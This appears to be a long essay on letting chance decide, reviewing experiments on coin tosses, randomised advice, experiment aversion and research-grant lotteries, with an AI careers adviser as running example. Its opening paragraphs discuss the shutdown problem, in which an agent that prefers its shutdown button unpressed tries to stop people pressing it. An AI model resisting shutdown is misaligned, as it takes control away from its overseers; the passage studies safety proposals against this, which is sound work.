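Researchers also want AI systems to choose randomly for reasons unrelated to fairness between options. Benavoli and colleagues describe a proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that people need to be able to shut down. An agent that prefers its shutdown button to stay unpressed will try to stop people pressing it, and one that prefers the button to be pressed will try to get it pressed. An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

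Thornley and colleagues propose training agents to choose at random where they should have no preference, such as between running for a shorter and a longer time. The random choice is a sign that the agent will not go out of its way to influence the shutdown button. An AI career adviser, by contrast, randomises because the user's values do not rank the options, and whether the adviser has preferences of its own is a separate question. Benavoli and colleagues take another approach to shutdown, in which obeying the shutdown instruction has absolute priority over every other task.

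Other researchers want a model's answers to match the spread of opinion in a population. If 60% of people in the school-leaver's position preferred nursing, the model would answer "nursing" 60% of the time. This is useful for simulating a survey, but as advice it would be a lottery weighted towards the popular option. Other people's preferences don't make nursing better for her.

Models also have trouble matching the demographics of a population. Zhao and colleagues told the six models in the coat experiment to follow American census figures for the people they described. GPT-4o made 75% of them men, against a target of 49.5%, while Llama 4 Scout made 97% of them women. The target for Hispanic people was 20%, and GPT-4o described none in 1,000 attempts.

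## Experiments on people who let chance decide for them

Philosophers who call careers incomparable have mostly relied on their own reactions to examples. In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) instead gave the small improvement test to people who are paid to do short tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website.

### Whether people find careers incomparable

Messerli and Reuter asked 99 people to compare a successful career as a lawyer with a successful career as an artist, and 97 others to compare careers at two law firms. People could answer that the first option was better, worse, or neither better nor worse. The second question repeated the comparison with two extra holidays added to the first option. The third asked whether the first option was better with the extra holidays than without them.

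Of the 42 people who ranked neither law nor art higher, 33 still ranked neither higher once the law career came with extra holidays. Of the 92 who ranked neither law firm higher, only 9 gave the same answer after the improvement. A second study found a similar contrast in less serious choices. Of the people who ranked neither going out with friends nor doing sports higher, 60% still ranked neither higher after a $1 improvement to one of them, but 77% of those who were undecided between two fitness clubs switched to the improved one.

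To fit the small improvement test completely, a person also has to say that law with the holidays is better than law without them. Only 20 of the 33 did, so about one in five of the 99 people gave all three answers, while 57 preferred one of the careers from the start. Some people make the judgements that philosophers describe, but an assistant that treated law and art as incomparable for everyone would be wrong about many people.

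These answers could also come from ignorance, since it is hard to predict how a career in art will turn out. Messerli and Reuter reply that most people know what an evening with friends is like, and the pattern appeared in that case too. They also think it implausible that people who couldn't tell which option they preferred would still be unable to tell after one option was slightly improved. The first reply is better, because someone who is very unsure which career would suit her will stay unsure after such a small improvement.

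In a third study, 71 people who ranked neither law nor architecture higher said how many extra days of holiday would make them choose one of the two. They asked for about nine days on average, and people who cared more about holidays did not ask for noticeably fewer. Messerli and Reuter take this as evidence that the careers were roughly comparable, as Chang would say. They argue that if the careers could not be compared at all, people would choose for the sake of the holidays, so those who valued holidays most would need the fewest. However, the scale only ran from 0 to 21 days, so even people whom no number of days would persuade had to give a number.

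### Whether people object to a coin toss

In their later experiments, Reuter and Messerli let people name their own pair of drinks, events or university courses that they could not rank. They then offered a 5% discount on one of the two. Among people who still could not rank the pair, 17 of 29 said the discounted course was better than the same course at full price. Only 6 of 21 said this about drinks and 3 of 14 about events.

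This is odd, because between 85% and 91% of people preferred the discount when the researchers asked only that question. Reuter and Messerli suggest that people sort options into broad grades, and that someone who has just decided that a small discount doesn't matter will carry that attitude into the next question. A developer who used the small improvement test to train an assistant should therefore probably ask a separate group of people whether the small change makes the option better.

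The researchers also asked whether tossing a coin would be appropriate. They counted a choice as simple if the discount settled it and as hard if it did not.

| Choice | Simple: coin toss appropriate | Hard: coin toss appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Two drinks | 21 of 33 | 11 of 21 |
| Two events | 18 of 24 | 11 of 14 |
| Two courses | 14 of 25 | 15 of 29 |

About half the people who faced a hard choice between courses accepted a coin toss, and people who faced a simple one were about as willing. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a difference of 20 percentage points. The importance of the choice had a clearer effect. When people imagined living in one of two countries for a year, 75% thought a coin toss was appropriate, compared with 50% when they imagined staying for 25 years. One participant who objected wrote, "Can't leave a major decision to random chance."

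So the school-leaver may well object to a coin toss because a career matters so much, whether or not her options are incomparable. But these choices were imaginary, so nobody had to live with the result.

### People who randomise when money depends on it

Economists have tested whether people will let chance decide for them. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) had laboratory participants choose between pairs of gambles and paid them for one round selected at random. In one part of the experiment, participants faced the same questions again at long intervals, without warning. In another, they answered the same question three times in a row and knew beforehand that they would. Someone who picked the first gamble twice and the second once in effect held a lottery with a two-in-three chance of getting the first gamble.

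When the same choice between two gambles was repeated far apart, 90% of participants changed their answer at least once, compared with 71% when the repetitions came in a row. On some questions, participants could also pay a small fee to have a simulated coin toss choose for them, and 29% did so at least once. They varied their answers and bought coin tosses almost entirely on questions where neither gamble was clearly better.

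People might answer the same question differently at long intervals because their tastes changed or they made a mistake. These explanations are less convincing when someone sees the question three times in a row, although Agranov and Ortoleva accept that their data cannot rule out tastes changing that quickly. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79% of those who had varied their answers to questions repeated in a row said they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify. When the researchers asked one question with stakes ten times higher, half the participants still varied their answers. In shorter experiments without gambles, 34% varied their answers when choosing between payments at different times, and 42% when dividing money among participants.

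Hedging is a serious alternative to incomparability as an explanation of why people let chance decide. In one theory that Agranov and Ortoleva consider, a cautious person has several value functions and judges each option by the one that rates it lowest. A simplified version can use the school-leaver's two functions.

| Option | First function | Second function | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 10 | 6 | 6 |
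| Nursing with the grant | 7 | 11 | 7 |
| Even draw between them | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

A cautious school-leaver would say that nursing with the grant is better than music, so she can rank the two. She would still prefer a coin toss to either and might pay for one. An assistant therefore can't infer from her willingness to toss a coin that she can't rank her options. It is also doubtful that the coin gives her the protection she wants, because she will end up with only one career, and one of her functions will give it a low score.

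In a later experiment, Agranov and Ortoleva (*Ranges of Randomization*, 2023) kept one option fixed and varied the other, for instance by comparing a gamble with different sums of money. Most participants chose to randomise on most questions, and over wide ranges of value. People who were merely indifferent would have stopped after a small change to one option. But cautious people could also randomise over a wide range, as the table shows.

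Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, looked more directly for incomplete preferences, using a prospect with unknown odds. In the theories they tested, a person considers several estimates of the odds and prefers one prospect to another only if it is better on every estimate. About half the participants behaved as a version of this theory predicts. Cettolin and Riedl ruled out mistakes, distorted views of probability, and indifference that does not carry over from one pair of options to the next, as when differences too small to notice add up. This is good evidence that people can be unable to rank options without being indifferent between them. But the participants' difficulty came from not knowing the odds, whereas two careers are incomparable only if full information would not settle which is better.

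Adeney, in *Motivating Mixtures*, designed an experiment to separate three explanations of why people mix options. The main explanation was that people's choices vary by chance anyway. Incomplete preferences and a real taste for mixing risks both appeared in the data but explained only a small share of it. This conflicts with the motives most of Agranov and Ortoleva's participants reported. People who randomise in a laboratory may therefore have many different reasons, and it is hard to say how many of them face incomparable options.

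### University applications

In *Flipping a coin*, Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018) studied a decision much closer to the school-leaver's. Applicants to German universities submitted several rankings of the places they wanted to a central clearinghouse at the same time, though only one ranking would count. According to Agranov and Ortoleva, a significant fraction submitted rankings that contradicted each other, even when they had no tactical reason to.

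An applicant who puts Munich above Berlin in one list and below it in another leaves the choice between them to the system. Dwenger and colleagues found that this pattern was consistent with coin tossing and substantially affected who was admitted where. However, application records don't show motives, and some applicants may have misunderstood the rules or wrongly thought that tactics mattered.

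The researchers therefore also ran experiments that imitated the main features of university choice. Between 15% and 53% of participants chose a lottery over a certain outcome, with the highest share when the lottery was a free coin toss. *Flipping a Coin* (Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2014), an earlier version of the work, explains this by an aversion to responsibility. If a person regrets a bad outcome less when she did not choose it, she may prefer a coin toss to either option.

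This explanation doesn't require incomparable options either. Someone might think nursing slightly better than music and still want a coin to decide, so that she won't blame herself if nursing goes badly. An assistant that drew lots for her would relieve her of responsibility, but it would also give her an even chance of getting the option she thinks worse. Asking what she is afraid of regretting would probably help her more.

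### A coin toss as a prompt

A coin toss can also help people who don't intend to follow the result. In *Solve the dilemma by spinning a penny*, Jaffé, Douneva and Greifeneder (2020) call the coin a "decider" when people do what it indicates, and a "catalyst" when they notice that they like or dislike the result and act on that feeling.

*Catalyzing decisions* (Jaffé, Reutner and Greifeneder, 2019) reports two studies that support the second use. In the first, people who used a random aid had stronger feelings about their options. In the second, which tested a different aid, people who used it reported a stronger sense of suddenly knowing what they wanted than people who did not. The researchers' explanation is that a result makes people imagine actually getting the option it selects.

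*Toss and turn or toss and stop* (Douneva, Jaffé and Greifeneder, 2019) reports five experiments with 997 people in total. Participants decided, for example, whether to extend an employee's contract or which medical charity should receive money. Those who saw the result of a coin toss were less likely to ask for more information before making a final decision. In a summary published by the University of Basel, one of the researchers adds that these participants kept to their preliminary decision at least as often as people who saw no coin toss. Seeing the result therefore seems to have made participants readier to stop deliberating without making them follow it.

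In these studies, a random result worked more as a prompt than as advice. If an assistant draws nursing by lot for the school-leaver and she feels disappointed, she has learned something she could not have learned from a list of salaries. But she should also imagine that it had drawn music. If that would have disappointed her just as much, she may only be feeling the loss of whichever career she has to give up, as one would expect with incomparable options. Even if she suddenly feels she knows what she wants, that is not evidence that she will still want it in ten years.

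Asking for less information helps a user only if she already has enough, so an assistant that uses a draw as a prompt should do it late in the conversation. It also has to tell her that the result is random, because otherwise she may treat her disappointment as a mistake to overcome.

### Levitt's coin tosses

*Heads or Tails* (Levitt, 2020) reports what is probably the closest test of random advice about how to live. In January 2013 Steven Levitt, an economist and co-author of *Freakonomics*, opened a website where people struggling with a decision could toss a coin. He advertised it through the Freakonomics podcast and blog, Reddit, and articles in the *Financial Times* and *Forbes*. In about a year it recorded 22,511 usable coin tosses. Among the important questions, the most common was whether to quit a job, with 2,186 tosses, followed by whether to end a relationship and whether to go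 back to school.

Participants first rated their happiness and estimated how likely they were to make the change they were considering. For most questions, one side of the coin, which Levitt calls heads, meant making the change, and the other meant keeping things as they were. The website encouraged people who got heads to make the change within two months and told the others to wait at least that long. Levitt surveyed participants after two months and again after six. About 30% had also named a friend or relative, whom he surveyed separately.

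#### How many followed the coin

After two months, 63% of those who replied had done what the coin indicated, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. On important questions the figure was 56%. After adjustment for other differences between participants, heads made people 11 percentage points more likely to report an important change and 36 points more likely to report a less important one, such as going on a diet.

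The coin toss influenced even people who had said beforehand that they were certain to make a change. About 80% of them made it after heads, but fewer than half did after tails. Levitt suggests that many participants had so little preference either way that wanting to help the research was enough to sway them, or that they expected to feel less regret if a coin had decided.

#### Whether they were happier

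Six months later, people who had made an important change were about one point happier on a ten-point scale than those who had not. But people who quit their jobs differ from people who stay in many other ways, so Levitt compared everyone who got heads with everyone who got tails, whatever they then did, because chance alone decided who was in each group.

On important questions, his figures imply that the heads group was about 0.24 points happier after six months. Heads had raised the share who changed by 11.2 percentage points. If the coin affected happiness only by leading some people to change, those people must account for the whole difference, so each of them gained on average

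0.24 ÷ 0.112 ≈ 2.1 points.

The table gives his estimates of this gain, with 95% margins of error calculated from his standard errors.

| Question | Gain after two months | Gain after six months |
|---|---|---|
| All important questions | 0.6 ± 1.0 | 2.2 ± 1.3 |
| All less important questions | −0.1 ± 0.2 | −0.1 ± 0.4 |
| Quit my job | 0.9 ± 3.5 | 5.2 ± 4.5 |
| End my relationship | 0.6 ± 1.6 | 2.7 ± 2.5 |
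| Go back to school | −0.6 ± 2.3 | 0.0 ± 2.5 |

For the important questions taken together, the gain is clear only after six months. The estimated gain from quitting a job, about five points on a ten-point scale, is hard to take literally because few changes in life have so large an effect, and the margin of error is almost as large as the estimate. Of these questions, whether to go back to school is the closest to the school-leaver's. The estimate for it shows no gain, but the margin of error is wide enough that the true effect could be a large gain or a large loss.

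#### How far to trust the results

The participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, and many were fans of Levitt who knew that he wanted them to follow the coin. He accepts that other people would probably follow it less. Many participants also dropped out. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys after two months and 8,159 after six, but the number fell partly because he ended the study before some people's six-month survey was due.

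Reports from friends and relatives let Levitt check for bias. On important questions, people who had followed the coin were five to seven percentage points more likely to answer his surveys than people who had not. Levitt estimates that this could explain about a fifth of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions after two months, and 25–30% after six. He found no sign that happy people who got heads were especially likely to reply, a bias that would have distorted the happiness results more seriously. But that check covered only 478 people at six months and could have missed a sizeable difference. The reports from friends were also too few to confirm independently that the changes had made people happier.

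The calculation could also be wrong if the coin affects happiness without changing what people do. For example, someone who gets heads but stays in her job may feel guilty about ignoring the coin, as may someone who gets tails but leaves. Because Levitt divides by the small share of people whom the coin influenced, even a slight effect of this kind would appear about nine times larger in the result.

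#### What the results mean for a draw

If Levitt is right, many of his participants would have been happier making the change, but they failed to see this or were too cautious to act. People care about more than happiness, so staying in a job and leaving it might still be incomparable overall. But for those participants who mainly wanted to be happier, the change would have been the better option, and an even coin toss gave it only a 50% chance of being selected.

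In *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), a press release from Oxford University Press, Levitt therefore advises people who cannot decide to choose whichever action represents a change, rather than toss a coin. If the school-leaver has grown up on the farm, that rule counts against staying there, though the evidence for it comes mostly from people who left jobs and partners. The rule does not help her choose between music and nursing, because both would be changes.

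Levitt's website offered coin tosses between two new options. People tossed 959 coins over what to study and 656 over which college to attend. He left these out of the happiness analysis because one person's two colleges have little in common with another's. Everyone in the study tossed a coin, so he could compare people who got heads with those who got tails, but he could not compare either group with people who made up their own minds.

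## How people judge decisions and advice that come from chance

The people in Levitt's study had all gone to a website to toss a coin, which few people or institutions would do. In his 1987 lectures, Elster asks why lotteries are so rare despite the many good arguments for them. He answers that people hate to admit that reasons can't settle a choice: "Rather than accept the limits of reason we prefer the rituals of reason." If he is right, the school-leaver may distrust an assistant that says it ordered her three careers at random, even if she agrees that it had no reason to put any of them first.

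### Elster's explanation

Elster thinks people want reasons to settle each choice directly. Having a good reason to toss a coin doesn't satisfy them, because the toss still determines the choice. In earlier centuries people could avoid this problem by seeing the result as God's will or fate, and some drew lots to find the best time to consult an astrologer.

People also dislike close decisions. After choosing, and sometimes before, they tend to rearrange the arguments until their option looks clearly better. Elster suspects that the reason is fear of regret. Someone who tosses a coin admits that the decision was close, so she may well regret her choice if she learns more later.

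Elster describes an unpublished experiment in which Amos Tversky offered people two apartments. They could take one or keep looking, at the risk of losing both. Some people saw two good apartments, one cheaper and the other nearer the campus. Others saw two rather poor ones, one of which was cheaper and nearer. More people kept looking when the apartments were good, although they had more to lose. Elster concludes that people wanted a clear-cut decision more than a good apartment.

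A commander who tosses a coin so that the enemy cannot predict the attack may have chosen the best method available, but will still face harsh criticism if it fails. Two people may both think a coin toss is fair when they agree to it, but the loser may then complain that they never got a proper hearing.

A draw doesn't reliably spare the loser's feelings either. Elster cites a study of the American draft lottery in which the losers tended to think less of themselves, perhaps because people like to believe the world is just. But magistrates in seventeenth-century England sometimes asked rival candidates for Parliament to draw lots, on the grounds that losing that way would not damage anyone's reputation. One candidate refused because he did not want people to think rumours had cost him the voters' support.

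This explanation can be tested. If Elster is right, people should reject a coin toss even when they agree that the arguments are equally strong. They should mind it less when there is little to regret, when they have given up hope of finding a better reason, or when the role of chance is harder to see.

### Fair but inappropriate

*Decisions by coin toss* (Keren and Teigen, 2010) reports ten experiments that tested these predictions, mostly with Dutch students. In the main scenario, a car accident has critically injured a woman of 69 and a man of 32, and the hospital has only one free intensive care bed. One doctor wants to save the woman because the man caused the accident. Another wants to save the man because he has longer to live. A third thinks the two arguments are equally strong.

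Some participants judged which argument was stronger or whether the two were equal. Others chose whether to save the woman, save the man or toss a coin. The table shows the results for this scenario and three others.

| Scenario | Judged the arguments equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Accident: most appropriate action | 59% | 17% |
| Accident: fairest action | 76% | 36% |
| One kidney for two patients | 53% | 26% |
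| Whose name goes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Theatre or concert | 42% | 52% |

If the two groups in the first row were alike, at least 42% of people (59 minus 17) would have called the arguments equal and still refused the coin. The gap shrank or reversed when less was at stake, and the differences in the last two rows could be due to chance. Both results fit Elster's explanation.

However, the people who refused the coin had to name a patient instead. Some may have changed their minds about the arguments, but others may have picked a patient for no reason, which is as arbitrary as tossing a coin. So the experiments are good evidence that people dislike coins in serious cases, but weaker evidence that they dislike arbitrary choices. When an assistant has to put some career first, a user who objects to a shuffled list might accept an equally arbitrary order if the assistant didn't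 mention chance.

#### Giving up on a better reason

In one experiment, Keren and Teigen tried to make it clearer that no better solution was coming. In the ordinary version of the accident, 23% of participants chose the coin. The share rose to 48% when neither of the first two doctors would give way, and to 40% when the third doctor asked whether there was any better alternative. Some of the resistance therefore seems to come from the hope of finding a deciding reason, as Elster thought, but more than half still rejected the coin in both changed versions.

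Another experiment removed the competing arguments by making both patients middle-aged women and not mentioning who had caused the accident. People who read only this story rated the acceptability of a coin toss at 3.0 out of 10, about the same as the 3.3 from those who read only the original. Each group then read the other story, and the ratings became 5.5 for the two women and 1.7 for the man and the older woman. People apparently needed to see a case with arguments on each side before they noticed that the other case had none.

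#### Hiding the coin

People's answers differed greatly between wordings that could all describe the same procedure. In one group, only 30% would toss a coin to decide which accident victim to save, but 67% of a second group would "use a random device" and 78% of a third would give both victims an equal chance. Keren and Teigen suggest that an abstract description draws attention to the aim of fairness, while mentioning a coin makes people picture someone tossing it.

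People don't think a coin is a poor random device. When the doctors had already decided to choose at random, the coin was the most popular of four methods, and more people ranked it as the fairest and the most random than any other. But 29% preferred to ask a nurse to decide, although only 10% thought this was the most random method. Perhaps some of them wanted a person to decide, even if that person's choice was no better informed than a coin flip.

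Football made a similar change. A coin toss put Italy into the final of the 1968 European championship, and the organisers later replaced coin tosses with penalty kicks. Keren and Teigen think that luck largely decides penalties too, but that spectators see them as a test of skill.

An assistant's developers could exploit this by writing that each career had "an equal chance of appearing first" and never mentioning a draw. More users would probably approve, but some of them would not realise that they were approving of a draw. A note that mentioned the draw would give the school-leaver a better idea of what the developers had done.

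#### When the person deciding is biased

Keren and Teigen found one circumstance that made a coin toss clearly more acceptable. In the kidney scenario, participants rated it at 3.7 out of 10 when the doctor knew neither patient, and at 5.5 on average when one was a distant relative of the doctor. Tossing a coin in the second case is the precaution Stone recommends, because it keeps a bad reason, the family tie, out of the decision. Even then, participants rated the coin toss no higher than simply giving the kidney to one of the patients.

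They also mention an unpublished experiment that is closer to the school-leaver's situation. A doctor carefully weighs two treatments for a single cancer patient, cannot decide between them, and tosses a coin. Participants strongly disliked this too, although there was no second patient to treat unfairly. Their dislike therefore can't come only from a feeling that deciding by chance deprives somebody of a fair share.

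Keren and Teigen argue that a coin gives people equal chances but not a fair process, because a fair process involves reasons. This would explain why people called the coin the fairest random method but an unfair way to decide who lives. But the experiments didn't directly test what people mean by a fair process, and participants may also have objected to a doctor avoiding responsibility. In an earlier study that Keren and Teigen discuss, people imagined dividing a dead woman's estate between her two daughters, who both wanted a piano. 63% preferred to have somebody they knew toss a coin for it, and 29% preferred to decide themselves. Unlike the doctor's decision, this one didn't involve a life, and somebody else would toss the coin.

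None of the participants in the ten experiments learned how the coin landed, so the experiments couldn't test Elster's suggestion that people who accept a draw beforehand turn against it once they lose.

### Judges who tossed coins

Courts have punished judges for leaving decisions to chance. Keren and Teigen recount that a judge in Wayne County, Michigan, tossed a coin to decide where two girls in a custody dispute would spend Christmas. The state's supreme court publicly reprimanded the judge and held that the coin toss had damaged public trust in the judiciary. A New York City judge was censured for tossing a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail for a defendant. The critics objected that the coin toss offended society's commitment to rationality, not that the sentence was wrong.

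The New York case fits Elster's remark about rituals especially well. Presumably nobody would have disciplined a judge who paused, looked thoughtful and said "30 days", even if nothing in the case favoured 30 over 20. But part of a judge's job is to give reasons that the losing side can examine and appeal against, so these reactions may reflect what people expect of judges more than what they think of chance. Courts have also demanded a draw. After people were thrown out of an overcrowded lifeboat in 1841, an American judge held that those with equal rights should have drawn lots.

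A school-leaver may expect a careers adviser to give reasons, as a litigant expects a judge to. If so, she could object to a random recommendation because it isn't the service she asked for, even if she doesn't mind people deciding by coin toss in general.

### Random assignment between two acceptable policies

Researchers can also assign people to treatments by chance to learn which treatment works better. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019) found in 16 studies with 5,873 people that people often object to this even when they would accept either treatment for everyone (*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*).

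In the first study, participants read about a hospital director who wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. One group read that he had the checklist printed on the doctors' badges, another that he put it on posters, and the rest that he randomly assigned patients to one or the other to see which saved more lives. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the appropriateness of the badges at 3.9, the posters at 4.4 and the experiment at 2.7. Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern among healthcare workers and in six of seven other areas, including genetic testing and pensions, but not in the seventh, basic income.

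Most of this probably isn't an aversion to chance, though it looks like one. In one version, a doctor prescribes one of two approved drugs to all his patients, or gives each drug to half of them at random. In another, patients at a walk-in clinic see whichever doctor is free, and different doctors prescribe different drugs, so chance already determines which drug a patient gets. The gap in ratings between the experiment and the single policies was about 30% smaller at the clinic, but it did not disappear. When participants explained their ratings of the experiments, no more than 6% complained about randomisation, while 24% complained that the director or doctor was experimenting on people and 18% that he had not told them or asked for their consent. These comments give little support to the idea that chance itself was the problem, although people don't always know why they dislike something.

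#### The objection about averages

In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) argued that the results could arise even if nobody disliked experiments. Suppose a restaurant serves a dessert containing either milk or peanuts. If 30% of customers can't have milk and a different 30% can't have peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30%, but a random choice between them is unacceptable to 60%. The right comparison is between each person's rating of the experiment and their rating of whichever policy they like less.

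Each of Meyer and colleagues' participants had rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues had to estimate the lower of the two ratings each person would have given the policies. They collected new data on how strongly people's ratings of the two policies correlate, and used this to pair up ratings from the original studies. Across seven scenarios, the average rating was 3.48 for the experiments and 3.44 for the less popular policies, so the aversion to experiments disappeared.

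The checklist and drug scenarios drew a different objection. Only people who read about the experiment learned that the hospital director had two ways to save lives and was withholding one from each patient. Likewise, only the doctor who ran an experiment seemed unsure how to treat his patients. Participants might have been reacting to that information.

#### Replies and replications

Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, answered the statistical objection by asking 1,955 people to rate both policies and the experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people on average rated the experiment below whichever policy they liked less. The exception was the design of self-driving cars. Because everyone saw all the options, the study also partly answers the objection about information, though the experimenting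 doctor may still have seemed less sure of himself.

Participants were more divided than the averages suggest. About 24% called the experiment inappropriate but objected to neither policy. When participants ranked the three options, 44% put the experiment last and 37% put it first. So "people object to experiments" is a poor summary of even the studies that most support it.

Nina Mažar and two colleagues then ran seven replications with 5,200 people in several countries. *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize* (Mažar, 2023) concludes that there is not enough evidence for a common pattern of aversion. According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, only the replication that copied an original study exactly found the effect. The other six changed the wording, for instance by describing the policies in the past tense, and gave people more ways to respond.

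Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that an exact replication that finds the effect again is evidence for it. They argue that the other six studies changed many things at once, so nobody can tell which change mattered. Participants had to read long descriptions and then rate several hospitals on six questions each, and they may have stopped paying attention. Bas and colleagues add that answers to some of the six questions did show the aversion.

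Some people object to an experiment comparing two policies even though they accept both, but how many do so depends heavily on the wording and the subject, and nobody has worked out which details matter. The dispute is also more about experiments than about chance. It would apply directly to an assistant whose company shuffled careers to find out which order got the most clicks. Telling users that the results would improve the service might not reduce objections much, because Meyer and colleagues found almost no difference when they told participants that everyone would later get whichever treatment worked best. A company that shuffles the list only to avoid favouring a career is not experimenting on anyone, so it has less reason to worry about these objections.

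### From coins to an AI adviser

In all these scenarios somebody makes a decision that affects other people, whereas the school-leaver would be getting advice about her own life from a machine and could ignore it. Uni Nova's *How tossing coins can help* describes a University of Basel project that is closer to her situation. Participants put together a five-course meal from dishes that were all very tempting, and tossed a coin before each decision. The researchers asked them to treat the result as an aid, not an instruction.

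The diners knew that the suggestion was random, as the school-leaver would if the assistant told her. Levitt's participants also knew, and many of them still followed the coin, so telling people that a result is random does not necessarily stop them from acting on it. But both groups had tossed a coin because somebody invited them to. The school-leaver asked for advice, and might feel differently on learning that part of it came from a random number generator. Unlike either group, she would also get an adviser's own assessment of the options alongside the result.

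Telling her could also affect how much she trusts the rest of the answer. In the four studies where Meyer and colleagues analysed people's comments, 9.5% of participants wrote that the experts already knew, or should have known, which treatment was right. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people trust experts less once the experts admit to being unsure. If users react this way to an assistant that can't rank three careers, they may also doubt its information about entry requirements and pay, which doesn't depend on the draw. But Keren and Teigen's participants were more willing to accept a coin toss when the doctor had a personal interest. Users who suspect that colleges pay to be listed first might therefore trust a shuffled list more than one whose order is unexplained.

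People might also treat the order of a list as either a small matter or a large one. Which career comes first seems about as trivial as the choice between a theatre and a concert, for which half the participants accepted a coin toss. But the list informs a serious decision, and its order may slightly change the chance that she takes up music. One of Keren and Teigen's experiments suggests that this could be enough to put people off. They gave the hospital a second, older intensive care unit, so that the coin only decided which victim had an 80% chance of survival and which had 40%. In this version, 29% of participants chose the coin, compared with 31% when the loser was certain to die. Making the effect of chance less certain did not make using a coin more acceptable, at least when lives were at stake.

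Explaining why the assistant can't rank the careers might help, since more people accepted the coin when the scenario made clear that no better solution was available. But Keren and Teigen described the opposing arguments as "equally strong", which suggests a tie. Incomparability is harder to explain, because a user who reads that neither career is better may conclude that the two are equally good, or that the assistant hasn't researched them properly. The assistant could instead say that a £500 grant would make nursing better than the same course without the grant, but still not better than music. This lets the user compare a pair that can be ranked with a pair that can't, which participants in the experiment with the two middle-aged women needed to do to see the difference.

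To separate these effects, researchers could give school-leavers the same three careers in random order. One group would get no note about the order, another would read that it was random, and a third would also read why the careers could not be ranked. The researchers could then compare how often people favoured the top career, whether they could explain afterwards why it had come first, and how competent they thought the assistant was. Repeating the study with weekend trips would show how much the stakes matter. Asking people whether they approve of the note would not be enough, because the answer may depend on the wording, as it did when Keren and Teigen offered one group a coin toss and another an equal chance.

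## Lotteries and random orders in use

Research funders, election officials and regulators use lotteries and random orders where people have a stake in the result. Some have published their rules for who enters the draw, their reasons for using chance and the results.

### Grants that a ranking cannot separate

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) spends around a billion francs a year on research. Since 2021 it has been able to draw lots when it has enough money for only some of a group of equally good proposals, according to its *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*. Deciding which proposals belong in that group is the difficult part.

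Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, describe how the foundation does it. Panel members grade each proposal independently. A statistical model treats each grade as a measurement of the proposal's true quality, distorted by chance and by how strict the panel member is. It then estimates how likely each proposal is to be better than each of the others. A proposal's expected rank is

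1 + the sum of the probabilities that each other proposal is better.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that A is better than B, a 95% chance that A is better than C, and only a 55% chance that B is better than C. The expected ranks of A, B and C are then 1.15, 2.35 and 2.5. If there is money for two grants, A should clearly get one, but the votes hardly distinguish B from C.

The model also gives each proposal a range that has a 50% probability of containing its rank. The foundation draws a provisional line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford, and any proposals whose ranges overlap that line can go into a draw. Heyard and colleagues tried this on a call for fellowships from February 2020. The medicine panel had discussed 14 proposals and could fund seven. The method selected five for funding, rejected five and left four in a draw for the last two places. Three of the five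 panels had a clear gap at the line, so they needed no draw.

Heyard and colleagues call the figure of 50% "a political choice" that keeps the groups small, because lotteries are controversial. The figure does not follow from the statistics, and a wider range would send more proposals into the draw. Somebody has to decide how much disagreement is enough to leave two options unranked, as with the range of permissible weights in Wang's proposal for AI agents.

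The model also assumes that every proposal has one true quality, so disagreement between panel members counts as error. Some of that disagreement may instead come from members weighting the criteria differently. In interviews for CultureBase's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), which the foundation commissioned, panel members said they did not know how much weight to give each criterion. If one member cares most about originality and another about feasibility, two proposals may be incomparable, and more votes would not show which is better. Such proposals may still enter the draw, because disagreement widens their ranges, but the official reason would be uncertainty about their quality, not incomparability.

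Panel members told the evaluators that 5–10% would be a suitable share of proposals to decide by lot, and some thought the current share could be 25–33%. The actual share was 6% of all submitted proposals, ranging from 0% to 12% by scheme. Some panels use the lottery much more than others, and one sent 29% of the proposals it discussed into the draw, which may explain the overestimates.

Most applicants, reviewers and panel members supported random selection near the funding line if the foundation did it well. A minority of panel members saw it as an abdication of responsibility. Another said that without a lottery "you are really going to invent arguments to reject", which is very close to Elster's complaint about the rituals of reason.

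### A wider pool at the British Academy

The British Academy, which funds humanities and social sciences in the UK, relies much more on chance. Since 2022 it has awarded its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000, in two stages. Under the *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2026-2027*, assessors first decide only whether an application is good enough to fund, judging its quality, the applicant's record, the methods, the timescale and the costs. Every application that passes then enters a random allocation.

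About 60% of applicants have passed into the pool in each round, according to the British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). In the 2025–26 round the Academy made 244 awards, a success rate of 19%. If 60% passed in that round too, an application in the pool had about one chance in three of an award.

The Academy says it uses a draw because it is simple and transparent, reduces assessors' work and leaves less room for unconscious bias. The last reason is Stone's sanitizing effect, but a draw excludes good reasons as well as bad ones. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) objects that an even draw among all proposals above a threshold can fund one while rejecting another that is clearly better. This is the same mistake as drawing plain nursing when nursing with the grant was available.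 The Swiss method mostly avoids it by keeping the pool small, but panels have to rank all the proposals first, which is the work the Academy wanted to spare its assessors.

#### Whether a lottery changes who applies

Elster warned that the pool of applicants would soon change if research councils awarded grants by lot. It did change at the Academy, where the number of applications rose by about 70%. Over 1,100 people applied in the latest round that the Academy reported in April 2025, compared with about 600 before the trial.

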